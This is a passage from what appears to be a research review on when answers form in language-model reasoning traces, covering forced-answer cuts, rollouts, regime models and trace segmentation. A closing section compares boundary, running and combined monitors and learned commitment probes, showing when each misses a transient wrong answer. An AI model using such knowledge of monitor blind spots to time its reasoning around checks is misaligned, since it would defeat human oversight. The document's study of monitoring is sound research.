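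Trace length can also affect how sudden the climb looks. Responses with thinking mode off had from dozens of steps to a little over a hundred, while thinking traces had hundreds and sometimes more than a thousand. If a model works out the same result in ten short paragraphs instead of one long one, a sudden climb can become gradual without any change in the calculation. Du and colleagues also left out thinking traces with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, so we don't know how answers form in the longest ones.

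### Late commitment in long addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that correct answers to addition problems became stable only near the end of the trace. Three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive phases of training, wrote a trace for each of 77 problems with four-digit or six-digit numbers. Dalton then cut the traces after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step and forced all three versions to answer from each shortened trace.

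For traces that ended correctly, the accuracy of the forced answers followed a U shape. The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, but accuracy dropped sharply after the first few steps, stayed low or unstable for much of the trace, and recovered near the end.

The model may still have the answer despite the drop. Someone adding 4,786 and 2,547 by columns first adds 6 and 7 to get 13, then writes 3 and carries 1. A model that has to answer at that point may output 3 or 13, even if it could have produced 7,333 before it started. Dalton suggests that partial results in the text may shift the output while information about the full answer remains in the hidden states.

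Dalton counted a model as committed from the first cut after which every forced answer was correct. Halfway through the trace, at most 18.8 per cent of cases met this standard for any combination of the version that wrote the trace and the version that answered. The maximum was 44.4 per cent at 80 per cent of the trace, and the range was 40.0 to 84.4 per cent by the end.

This standard is strict because one wrong answer near the end cancels every correct one before it. If each forced answer had an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, 20 in a row would all be correct only 36 per cent of the time. A trace that settles on a wrong answer never counts as committed, which partly explains why the figures at the end are below 100 per cent.

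Late commitment can still be sudden on each trace, because averaging across traces could produce the smooth rise in the share that have committed. Dalton's results are therefore evidence about when answers become stable, not about whether each answer formed gradually.

### Counting letters as a test of accumulation

Forced answers and rollouts show how an answer changes, but not how much each piece of evidence contributed to it. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) measured this with a task modelled on evidence-accumulation experiments. A model saw one letter per turn and had to decide which of two target letters appeared more often. In the standard version, it saw 40 letters, with 22 of one target and 18 of the other. After the last letter, it either answered directly or wrote a reasoning trace first.

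A running total solves the task perfectly. If xᵢ is +1 when letter *i* is the first target, −1 when it is the second and 0 when it is neither, then the total after each letter is

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ,

and the sign of the last total gives the answer. This is like the drift-diffusion model without the noise or the threshold. Every letter should count equally, wherever it comes in the sequence.

To find out how much each letter counted, Xue and colleagues fitted the equation

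y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error,

where *y* is the difference between the model's final scores for the two targets, T is the number of letters and b is a constant bias. The integration weight wᵢ is the average effect of a target letter at position *i* on that difference. Perfect counting would make all the weights equal.

Across seven models, the weights for direct answers were far from equal, with a small peak at the first letter, little weight through most of the sequence and a strong rise towards the end. Judged by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, the models did no better than an uninformed guess under most conditions. To see why such weights cause mistakes, suppose the letters are A, A, A, B, B, with weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. A appears more often, but its weights add up to 0.5 and those for B to 1.7, so the model wrongly answers B.

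The late rise resembles what a leaky accumulator would produce, where evidence is added to a running total and old evidence fades. If the total kept 90 per cent of its value after each letter, a letter ten places before the last would have about 35 per cent of the last letter's weight. But a leak alone would not produce the small peak at the first letter, and a model that kept no running total and responded mainly to the most recent letters could show the same late rise.

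After reasoning, the weights were nearly equal and the models did better. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models typically went back through the letters and wrote down counts, which suggests that the reasoning built a total that the direct answers lacked. The models might instead have formed the total while reading and needed the reasoning only to use it. Xue and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the second, because they didn't look for a running total in the hidden states.

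The reasoning got much longer as the number of letters increased, and its length depended much less on how close the two counts were. A process that stops once it has enough evidence would finish much sooner when one letter is clearly ahead. The results look more like Sternberg's memory search, in which people seemed to go through the whole list even after finding a match.

The experiment directly tests whether a model uses all the evidence equally, but it can't show when the answer forms. The weights come only from final answers, so they would be the same whether the total grew throughout the reasoning or the model worked it out in the last sentence. Researchers could distinguish these cases by forcing the model to answer at each point in the recount. The total may also grow step by step without any graded evidence passing through the text, because a written count such as "A: 12, B: 9" is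 a definite item that the model can pass on while it is still counting.

### One trace with three commitment points

Researchers can get different results even from a single trace if they define commitment differently. In this invented example, the final answer, 42, is correct.

| Sentences completed | Forced answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 20% |
| 1 | 17 | 22% |
| 2 | 42 | 30% |
| 3 | 42 | 38% |
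| 4 | 42 | 90% |
| 5 | 42 | 92% |
| 6 | 42 | 93% |
| 7 | 42 | 95% |
| 8 | 6 | 70% |
| 9 | 42 | 96% |
| 10 | 42 | 98% |

Scalena and colleagues would place the boundary at sentence 4, where confidence rises the most. Dalton would place it at sentence 9, because the forced answer is wrong at sentence 8. If we smooth the record as Datta and colleagues do, accepting a new answer only once it has lasted two sentences in a row, the final answer takes over at sentence 3 and the flip at sentence 8 disappears. Rollouts might favour 42 before the first sentence. The same trace could therefore support a claim of early, middle or late commitment.

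The choice of problems matters as much as the definition. When Dalton asked the three versions of the model to do sums without reasoning, they correctly answered 79 to 87 per cent of the problems they completed, so many of these problems would not have met Scalena and colleagues' requirement that reasoning be necessary. A small change to the prompt can also remove the process researchers want to study. Du and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B judge whether people who had posted stories online had behaved badly in them. When the prompt included an expert's supposed opinion, the share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the outcome fell from 58 per cent to 15 per cent.

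The differences between gpt-oss-20b and Gemma show that results from one model may not apply to another. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models.

### When steady change looks abrupt

Researchers who cut a trace only at the ends of sentences will see any change within a sentence as a jump. If confidence rises by two percentage points with each token of a 30-token sentence, it rises by 60 points between one cut and the next. This is Miller's point about grain size. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that commitment may happen in the middle of a sentence. Researchers could check for this by cutting the sentence with the largest rise at every token.

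The probability scale can also exaggerate a jump, as it did for predictions across layers. Suppose an answer has one rival and its score rises by 3.4 points in each sentence.

| Sentence | Lead over the rival's score | Probability of the answer | Rise since the previous sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1 | 0.6% | – |
| 2 | −1.7 | 15.4% | 14.8 points |
| 3 | 1.7 | 84.6% | 69.1 points |
| 4 | 5.1 | 99.4% | 14.8 points |

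The largest rise in probability is about 4.7 times the next largest, close to the ratio of 4.6 that Scalena and colleagues found. A steady internal change could therefore produce their result, but only if it were fast. On the probability scale, a change that takes three or four sentences can look like a single jump. But if the lead rose from −5 to 5 over 50 sentences, the largest rise in probability would be about five points, and the next largest would be almost the same. Their ratio is therefore good evidence against slow, even accumulation in most of those traces, but weaker evidence for an instantaneous switch.

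### A mixture test on single traces

Researchers can run a more powerful version of the human mixture test on reasoning traces, because they can sample many answers from the same point in a trace. Suppose we cut 200 traces halfway and find that half of the answers are correct. Every trace might have a 0.5 chance of leading to the correct answer. Alternatively, half of the traces might have a 0.1 chance and the other half a 0.9 chance, as we would expect if most had either not yet jumped to an answer or already done so.

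If we sample one answer per trace, we expect 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones in both cases, so we can't tell them apart. Sampling ten rollouts per trace makes the difference clear.

| Correct rollouts out of ten | Traces expected if half are at 0.1 and half at 0.9 | Traces expected if all are at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 93 | 11 |
| 3–7 | 14 | 178 |
| 8–10 | 93 | 11 |

The reason is visible in the variance. If we take *n* rollouts from each trace, and the traces' true chances have mean m and variance V, then

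variance of the number correct = nm(1 − m) + n(n − 1)V.

When *n* is 1, the second term is zero, so differences between traces have no effect on the spread. When *n* is 10, the variance is 2.5 if every trace is at 0.5, and 2.5 + 90 × 0.16 = 16.9 if the traces are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Even two rollouts per trace would help, because they would agree 82 per cent of the time in the split case and 50 per cent when every trace is at 0.5.

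Scalena and colleagues report a related pattern for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, where most of the model's confidence values were close to either the starting or the final level. But they pooled the values from all the sentences in a trace, so a gradual change could produce the same pattern. If confidence climbs gradually over ten sentences of a 100-sentence trace, 90 per cent of the values will still be close to one of those levels. To test whether the change is sudden, researchers need to look closely at the cuts around it.

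A split between 0.1 and 0.9 could also come from the problems. If half of them are easy for the model and half are hard, the traces will fall into two groups even if none of them changes suddenly. Researchers can avoid this by comparing many traces of the same problem and measuring each one at successive cuts. If the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1 to 0.9 with no values in between, even when they cut at every token, the change is as sudden as the text can show. If many traces spend several sentences near 0.5, a blend of two states can't explain the results.

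Small steps would be much harder to detect. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing two neighbouring points with 50 rollouts each can reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more when the share is near one half, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. Forced answers take less compute when the answer is a single token, because the model's output gives the probability without sampling. Researchers could use them to find the part of the trace where the answer changes, then run rollouts only at the cuts around it.

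## Where to divide a reasoning trace

Scalena and colleagues cut reasoning traces after each sentence, Du and colleagues at each paragraph break, and Dalton after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step. These are convenient places to stop a model, but its processing doesn't necessarily change there.

### One trace divided four ways

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The table shows four ways to divide an invented trace of its reasoning: at paragraph breaks, at the word "Wait", by the function of each sentence, and by regimes inferred from hidden states.

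| Sentence | Paragraph | Part by marker word | Function | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We need the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5. | 1 | 1 | Read | A |
| 2. I'll add the multiples of 3 and then the multiples of 5. | 1 | 1 | Plan | A |
| 3. The multiples of 3 add up to 63. | 2 | 1 | Implement | B |
| 4. The multiples of 5 add up to 50. | 2 | 1 | Implement | B |
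| 5. So the answer is 113. | 2 | 1 | Answer | C |
| 6. Wait. | 3 | 2 | Monitor | C |
| 7. Did I count 15 twice? | 3 | 2 | Verify | C |
| 8. Yes, so the sum is 113 − 15 = 98. | 3 | 2 | Implement | B |
| 9. The answer is 98. | 4 | 2 | Answer | B |

Dividing the trace by paragraph breaks gives four parts, by the marker word two, by function eight, and by regime four. The paragraph and regime divisions have the same number of parts but share only one boundary, after sentence 2. No boundary appears in all four divisions.

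Dividing a trace at punctuation or line breaks assumes that the model's formatting follows its processing. This method takes little work, and anyone who repeats it gets the same result, but the number of segments may mostly reflect the trace's length. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) split traces from three models at blank lines. The average paragraph had between 28 and 46 tokens for every combination of model and problem set, while the number of paragraphs per problem ranged from 14 to 469. Counting paragraphs in these traces was therefore close to counting tokens.

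Dividing by marker words assumes that a word such as "Wait" signals a change in what the model is doing. In the invented trace, the regime changes one sentence before the word appears, and the model could have checked its sum without writing "Wait". Dividing by function assumes we can tell what a sentence does from its wording and context. Dividing by regime makes the strongest assumption, that the hidden states follow one of a few rules at any moment and switch abruptly between them.

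Researchers don't agree on what a step is. Belkhiter and colleagues found four approaches in the literature: splitting at tokens or sentences, splitting at paragraphs, having the model insert special marks (or using its uncertainty to choose where to split), and asking a model to divide the text. They chose paragraphs because these seemed the most widely used. Using a common unit makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that paragraphs are the right unit.

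### Labelling sentences by function

The most developed functional scheme began with people. In the 1980s, Alan Schoenfeld studied recordings of students and mathematicians who thought aloud as they solved problems, and divided their work into episodes such as planning and checking. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, adapted the scheme to reasoning traces, with eight labels:

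- Read: restating the problem
- Analyze: working out relationships without calculating
- Plan: announcing the next step
- Implement: carrying it out
- Explore: trying out an idea tentatively
- Verify: checking a result or method
- Monitor: brief remarks such as "Let me think"
- Answer: stating an answer to the problem, whether final or provisional

Li and colleagues collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 olympiad-level maths problems. For some models they had only final responses, because the developers don't release their reasoning traces. GPT-5 labelled the sentences in batches. It received a guidebook, the problem, the preceding text and the labels already assigned, and had to justify each new label.

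To check GPT-5's labels, people annotated 7,067 sentences from nine of the problems. GPT-5 agreed with them on 86 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83. Agreement was lower for some labels. For example, of the sentences people labelled Analyze, GPT-5 gave 73 per cent the same label and labelled 16 per cent Implement.

This agreement is good for estimating how much of a trace is spent on each function, but less reassuring for finding boundaries. GPT-5 gave the right label to 95 per cent of the sentences that people called Implement. If errors were independent, it would get every label right in a run of ten such sentences only about 62 per cent of the time, and one error in the middle of the run creates two false boundaries. GPT-5 sees its earlier labels, so its errors probably cluster and the true figure may be higher.

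The guidebook also shows that the same marker word can appear in different categories. "Wait" alone counts as Monitor, but "Wait, the problem says..." can be Read, "Wait, but maybe..." is Explore, and "Wait, we don't know... yet" is Verify. A program that split traces at every "Wait" would put all of these in one category.

Li and colleagues point out that the labels have distinct vocabularies, with words such as "maybe" and "suspect" common in Explore. This is weak evidence that the functions are separate, because the guidebook lists "Maybe we can try..." as a sign of Explore, so some of the difference comes from the instructions.

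Other schemes produce different labels. Belkhiter and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to describe 6,897 steps in its own words, then merged its descriptions by hand into 13 types. When they had several models label the same 1,000 steps, GPT-4o-mini's labels were fairly consistent across repeated runs (0.78 on a related version of kappa). Their agreement with GPT-4o's labels was 0.60, and with those of the open model Mixtral only 0.39. If a boundary moves when the labelling model changes, it may reflect the labeller more than the trace.

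### Three phases on average

Li and colleagues report a three-phase pattern, which they call a "heartbeat". Read, Analyze and Plan dominate the beginning of a trace, Implement peaks in the middle, and Verify increases towards the end. Monitor is most common at the beginning and end, and Answer rises sharply at the very end.

To find this pattern, they divided every trace into 25 bins with equal numbers of tokens. For each label, they calculated what share of that label's tokens fell in each bin. The curves show where each label tends to occur, but not how common it is. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, Implement accounts for 36 per cent of tokens and Verify for 10 per cent. If Verify occurred at twice its average rate in the last bin and Implement at half its average rate, the bin would still contain almost as much Implement (18 per cent) as Verify (20 per cent).

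The averaging artefact is also a problem here, because an average over many traces can hide whether individual traces have phases. Suppose each trace has ten passages, and the share of traces that are checking rises steadily from 10 per cent in the first passage to 100 per cent in the last. This average curve could come from traces that calculate and then check until the end, with checking equally likely to begin at any passage. It could also come from traces in which each passage is a calculation or a check at random, with checks becoming more likely as the trace goes on. Only the first kind of trace has phases, and it switches 0.9 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for the second.

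Li and colleagues' own results suggest that many traces go back and forth. The patterns that best distinguished reasoning traces from ordinary responses were short loops such as Explore–Monitor, Monitor–Explore and Verify–Explore. A trace that keeps returning to exploring after a check does not go through three phases in order, even if checks become more common towards the end.

To address the worry about averaging, Li and colleagues compared seven areas of mathematics and found broadly similar shares of each label. The mix of labels is therefore fairly stable across areas, but this doesn't show that the labels come in a particular order, because shuffling the sentences in every trace would leave the shares unchanged. The mix also depends on difficulty. On easy problems, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 56 per cent of its tokens on Verify, compared with 11 per cent on the olympiad problems.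 A better test would count how often each trace returns to an earlier function and compare that count with the two cases above.

Belkhiter and colleagues instead forced an answer after every paragraph and aligned the traces at the first correct one. On average, that answer came within the first third of the trace. In traces that ended correctly, models mostly restated the problem and recalled definitions before that point, and verified and concluded after it. The forced answers don't depend on the labels, so this alignment can't create a step the way aligning trials on their own steepest rise can.

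However, paragraphs before the first correct answer also come earlier in the trace. If restating the problem becomes rarer as any trace goes on, a cut at an arbitrary early point would give a similar contrast. Researchers could check this by cutting each trace at the point where a different trace first reached its correct answer. Belkhiter and colleagues also plotted a running proportion, which can make a sudden shift look gradual. If ten paragraphs of restatement are followed by ten of checking, the proportion of restatement falls gradually from 100 to 50 per cent, although the change took place between two paragraphs.

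### Regimes in the hidden states

A regime model ignores the wording and looks for changes in the rule that takes one hidden state to the next. Let *zₜ* be a compressed version of the hidden state at the end of sentence *t*, and let *sₜ* be the regime at that point. Then

P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

zₜ₊₁ = A(sₜ) zₜ + b(sₜ) + noise.

The first line gives the probability of moving from regime *i* to regime *j*. The second predicts the next hidden state from the current one, using a matrix A and vector b specific to each regime.

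In a one-number example, regime A halves the current value and adds 10 at each step, while regime B halves it and adds 40. Under regime A, a value of 20 stays at 20. If the regime then switches to B, the value goes to 50, 65 and 72.5, and continues towards 80. The state changes gradually even though the rule changes all at once, so graded information can pass across a regime boundary.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a model of this kind to about 9,800 traces from eight models, mostly older ones such as Llama-2-70B. They kept 40 dimensions of the hidden states, which captured about half the variance. A single linear rule predicted 51 per cent of the variation in the next state. Its errors fell into clusters, and standard criteria suggested four clusters. With four regimes, the model predicted 68 per cent of the variation in traces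 it hadn't been fitted to.

The improvement on new traces is evidence that one linear rule is too simple, but it is weaker evidence for four phases of reasoning. The data contained only about four transitions per trace, which leaves little room for a sequence of lasting regimes. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed the smallest changes between sentences before fitting, to reduce what they considered jitter. If a model sometimes moves gradually, this filter would discard its smallest steps.

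### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning. To choose the number of regimes, K, they minimised the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC(K) = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln N,

where N is the number of sentences. Extra regimes always allow a closer fit, so the second term charges for the parameters they add. With a three-dimensional state, for example, going from four regimes to five adds 26 parameters. With 1,000 sentences, the fifth regime is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 90, or 0.09 per sentence.

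The table gives averages over four problem sets, with the base model first and the reasoning model second. "Regimes in use" counts a rarely visited regime as less than one. The last column measures how far the transition probabilities are from an even split among regimes.

| Model | Regimes in use | Chance of staying in the same regime | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 |
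| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |

The last column rises in every row, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent sign that reasoning training reorganises the transitions. But the column adds little to the other two. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than under an even split across K regimes, the distance equals the probability of staying minus 1/K. With K set to the number of regimes in use, this formula reproduces all eight values to within 0.02.

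The distance is also a poor measure of order. With five regimes and an 80 per cent chance of staying in the current one, the distance is 0.6 whether each regime always leads to the same next one or to any of the other four at random. A sequence of stages needs a preferred order, and this measure can't detect one here.

The difference in persistence is more convincing. Harrasse and colleagues repeated the comparison with five regimes for each version of a model, using grade-school problems that both versions had solved, so different success rates don't explain the difference. Qwen-14B stayed in one regime for an average of 2.9 sentences before reasoning training and 8.7 after it. Part of this increase may still come from writing style, since a model that writes nine sentences for a calculation will stay in a "calculating" regime longer than one that writes three.

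Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the regimes depend on the order of the trace by shuffling the sentences' compressed hidden states within each trace and fitting the model again. With the real order, switching between regimes predicted the next state slightly better than a single linear rule did, by 0.035 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. After shuffling, the switching model did worse than the single rule in every case. The regimes therefore reflect how the states follow one another, not only which states occur. Reasoning models tended to use more regimes than base models, but their gains with the real order were smaller in all six pairs reported for this test.

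### How a smooth process can produce regimes

A switching model has to describe a trace as a sequence of regimes, even if the trace changes gradually, just as the brain-recording models had to assign each moment to a single state. Comparing the switching model with a single linear rule doesn't solve this problem, because a linear rule would also fit a smooth curve poorly.

Suppose every step follows one smooth rule, in which the next value is the current value squared and then divided by 100. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best single straight line predicts about 94 per cent of the variation in the next value. Two lines, one for each half of the range, predict 99.6 per cent, and three predict 99.9. Adding a few regimes helps, but further ones make little difference. Harrasse and colleagues found the same pattern as they increased K.

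One trace starts at 99 and then takes values of roughly 98, 96, 92, 85, 73, 53, 28, 8 and 1. The two-line model would divide it into two persistent regimes, an "upper" one containing the first seven values and a "lower" one containing the last three, although the rule never changed.

The other controls wouldn't expose the mistake. Shuffling the values would destroy the relation between each one and the next. Harrasse and colleagues also found that prediction became much worse when they applied each regime's rule to the wrong sentences. That would happen here too, because a line fitted to the top half of a curve predicts the bottom half badly.

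The information criterion only partly protects against fitting too many regimes. When the number of sentences grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the gain per sentence needed to justify a fifth regime falls from 0.09 to 0.012. As data accumulate, the estimated number of regimes should settle at five if there really are five, but keep rising if the process is curved, because every extra line follows the curve a little better. This may be one reason more regimes were selected for reasoning models, which usually write longer traces and so supply more sentences.

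A fairer test would compare the switching model on new traces with a smooth nonlinear model, such as a small neural network, that has about the same number of parameters. Researchers could also generate artificial traces from the smooth model, fit the switching model to them, and count the regimes. If there are as many as in the real traces, the count is not evidence that the real traces change suddenly.

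Some models reason without writing anything, by feeding hidden states back into themselves, so their traces have no punctuation, markers or sentences to label. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) describes each run of some small models of this kind as a continuous path, measuring how far and in what direction the state moved at each of six steps. The researchers could describe changes in the path, such as a sudden widening at the third step in one model, without first assuming that it had regimes.

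### An additive-factors experiment on trace length

The additive-factors method doesn't need a list of boundaries in advance. To apply it to traces, the experimenter varies two features of a problem and measures the number of tokens in place of reaction time. Suppose we write each of several hundred arithmetic problems in four versions. The wording is plain or tangled, which should affect how long the model takes to set up the calculation, and the numbers are small or large, which should affect the calculation itself. The results might look like this:

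| Mean tokens | Small numbers | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain wording** | 300 | 700 |
| **Tangled wording** | 450 | 850 |

The interaction contrast is (850 − 450) − (700 − 300) = 0, as we would expect if the two factors lengthen different parts of the trace. If large numbers instead led the model to check its work more often, and it went back to the wording each time, tangled wording would lengthen the trace more with large numbers than with small ones. Traces with many loops should often produce such interactions.

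Token counts vary widely, so the experiment needs many traces. If the standard deviation in each cell is 400 tokens and the traces are independent, 100 traces per cell give the contrast a standard error of 80 tokens. Reducing it to 20 tokens takes 1,600 traces per cell, which is far easier with a model than with people. Using the same underlying problems in all four cells should also help, because differences between problems largely cancel out. The analysis should use raw token counts, not their logarithms.

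The durations of two mental processes may not add up to the total reaction time, because the processes can overlap. In a reasoning trace, the lengths of the passages always add up to the total length, because text can't overlap. Additive token counts therefore can't show that one operation finished before the next began. The model may have started on the calculation, inside its layers, while it was still writing out the problem.

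On the other hand, a researcher can see which passages grew. In the example, tangled wording should add 150 tokens to the passages that set up the problem and none to the calculation. If it adds 100 to the setup and 50 to the calculation, the totals still add, but wording has affected both parts instead of only the setup.

Xue and colleagues' letter-counting study can't be used for this test because it varied the number of letters and the closeness of the counts one at a time. It had no condition that combined both changes, which is needed to calculate an interaction contrast.

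Some existing experiments do cross factors. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with one to ten digits. They used 50 problems for each of the 40 combinations, with 32 attempts per problem, and recorded the average number of tokens. They were studying repeated attempts, but their records could also be used to calculate interaction contrasts. We should expect base and digit count to interact even if the model works in strict stages, because an unfamiliar base makes each digit harder and longer numbers have more digits. The design is therefore better for confirming a predicted interaction than for finding two separate parts.

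*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) comes closer to using a puzzle with separable parts. Models saw a series of trials and had to work out which two of 3 to 16 variables determined an outcome, and by which of ten logical rules. The experimenters crossed the number of variables with the number of trials beyond the minimum needed to identify the pair. They measured the combined length of the reasoning and final output in characters. Because the minimum depends on the number of variables, an additive analysis would have to use the number of extra trials, rather than the total, as the second factor. Extra trials might also affect two parts of the task at once, by giving the model more to read and making the answer easier to infer.

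### What token counts miss

*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a token count depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens, and that it doesn't equal computation, time or energy. The visible trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A factor could make a problem harder to process inside the model's layers without changing the trace's length, or double the length only by making the output wordier.

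Longer traces aren't necessarily better organised. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between token count and a measure of how efficiently the reasoning flowed (r = −0.05). Token counts mainly tracked puzzle difficulty.

The tendency to use more tokens on harder problems can reverse when problems become too hard. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that on failed runs DeepSeek V4 Pro used an average of 79,100 tokens at the easiest level and 54,800 at the hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed similar declines. The simplest explanation the paper offers is that the models abandoned lines of reasoning sooner.

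Giving up on problems would distort an additive test. In the arithmetic example, suppose the model abandons a fifth of the problems with tangled wording and large numbers after 400 tokens. The mean trace length for those problems falls from 850 to 760 tokens, and the contrast becomes −90, even though the factors affect separate parts whenever the model finishes. A limit on trace length could cause the same distortion by cutting off the longest traces. Researchers should therefore choose problems that the model nearly always solves, as Sternberg did with his memory task, and set the limit well above the longest trace they expect.

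### When a boundary is useful

No single method of division suits every purpose, but three tests would help to separate useful boundaries from arbitrary ones.

A useful boundary should appear in most traces of the same kind of problem, and different labellers should put it in roughly the same place. Harrasse and colleagues looked for this recurrence by training their compression of the hidden states on one set of problems and applying it to others. The transition probabilities of the regimes they then found scored at least 0.85 for similarity on three of the four sets. This is encouraging, but very different patterns of transitions can also score high. With four regimes and an 80 per cent chance of staying in the same one, a pattern in which regimes always follow one order would score 0.88 for similarity to a pattern in which they follow each other at random.

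A boundary should also predict something that was not used to draw it. In Harrasse and colleagues' Qwen-1.5B traces, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that another model had labelled as managing uncertainty, and 68 per cent of those labelled as self-checking. The regime model had not seen those labels. The match could still come from wording, since the hidden state at the end of a sentence carries information about its words. Forced answers on new traces would be a stricter test. If a boundary between calculating and checking is real, the forced answer should usually change before it and seldom after it, except when checking reveals a mistake.

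The most demanding test is whether the parts before and after a boundary can change separately, as the timing and rate of lever pressing did in Roberts's rats. In a trace, tangled wording in the problem should lengthen only the part before the boundary, and larger numbers should lengthen only the part after it. In the invented trace, the boundary between sentences 2 and 3 is a good candidate because it separates setting up the sum from carrying it out. The boundary at "Wait" is a worse candidate because the check after it exists only because of the mistake before it, so almost anything that changes the first part is likely to change the second.

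## What each view implies for monitoring and intervention

If a model reasons in processing stages, each stage ends with a finished result. A monitor (a person or program that watches for trouble while the model works) can wait for that result and check it. An edit can also target one stage. If the model has misread the problem, correcting the reading before the calculation starts should be enough, because the calculation has not yet used the misreading.

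Under continuous flow, a monitor has no finished result to wait for, so it needs a running estimate, such as the probability of each answer when the model is forced to answer after every sentence. Someone has to decide how high that estimate must be to trigger a warning. By the time anyone corrects an unfinished result, later operations will already have used part of it, so an edit's effect depends on how early and how large it is.

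Luo and colleagues found that rats accumulate evidence gradually and then commit to a choice. If a model works the same way, monitoring it requires both a running estimate of the answer before the model commits and a separate check for whether it has committed. Edits should come before the commitment point, since evidence that arrives later may have no effect.

### Three monitors on one trace

Suppose a model has to decide whether a bank's rules allow a transfer. The rules don't allow it, but the model sometimes leans towards "allowed". It reads the rules in sentences 1 to 4, applies them in sentences 5 to 8 and checks its work in sentences 9 to 12. The table gives invented probabilities that the model would say "allowed" if forced to answer.

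| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Allowed" (%) | 20 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 90 | 95 |

Suppose we want a warning whenever the wrong answer leads for at least three sentences in a row. That happens twice, in sentences 5 to 7 and 10 to 12. A warning about the brief lead in sentence 2 would be a false alarm.

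A boundary monitor checks only after sentences 4, 8 and 12. A running monitor checks after every sentence and warns when the probability rises above a threshold. A combined monitor also checks after every sentence, but warns only if the wrong answer still leads one sentence later.

| Monitor | Warns after sentence | Missed warnings | False alarms | Delay when it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 sentences |
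| Running, threshold 50% | 2, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Running, threshold 80% | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 sentence |
| Combined | 6, 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 sentence |

The boundary monitor misses the first error because the model has dropped it by sentence 8. If the model works in strict stages, the miss does no harm, because nothing used the wrong answer in the meantime. If results flow continuously, the error may already have affected something else.

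The combined monitor has the best record here, but it would have raised a false alarm if the lead in sentence 2 had lasted one sentence longer. Its second warning comes one sentence after the commitment point (sentence 10), so an edit that has to come before commitment must be made without confirmation. It may therefore make sense to respond to an unconfirmed rise with a minor intervention, such as asking the model to reread the rules, and to stop the model only after a confirmed rise.

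### Probes for the commitment point

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of computation. Scalena and colleagues instead trained a probe to tell from the hidden states of the last few sentences whether the model had no confident answer, a confident answer it would later drop, or its final answer. They took the training labels from forced answers on MATH-500. The probe fires when it chooses "final answer" for two sentences in a row. These are the results on held-out MATH-500 traces.

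| Model | Detected | Fired early | Missed | Exact hit | Median delay | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 48% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

The last column is the median share of the trace that a user would save by stopping when the probe fires. The paper defines the delay both as a number of sentences and as a share of the trace, but the percentages fit the second definition. Gemma usually reached its boundary after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, so a further delay of 30 per cent would leave roughly half of it to skip. "Detected" supposedly means that the probe fired within about two sentences of the boundary, but the detected, early and missed traces add up to about 100 per cent for each model, which suggests that "detected" also includes later firings.

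Gemma's probe failed to fire on a quarter of the traces and fired too early on another 16 per cent. But on the three other problem sets, which it wasn't trained on, it detected 98 to 99 per cent of boundaries and almost never fired early. The probes for the other two models did worse on some new problem sets, where detection fell to 69 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and 78 per cent for Qwen, and early firing rose to about 20 per cent for both. A probe's performance on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

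The probes can often detect that an answer has already settled, which is enough for a running monitor. But for all three models, they rarely identified the exact sentence where it settled.

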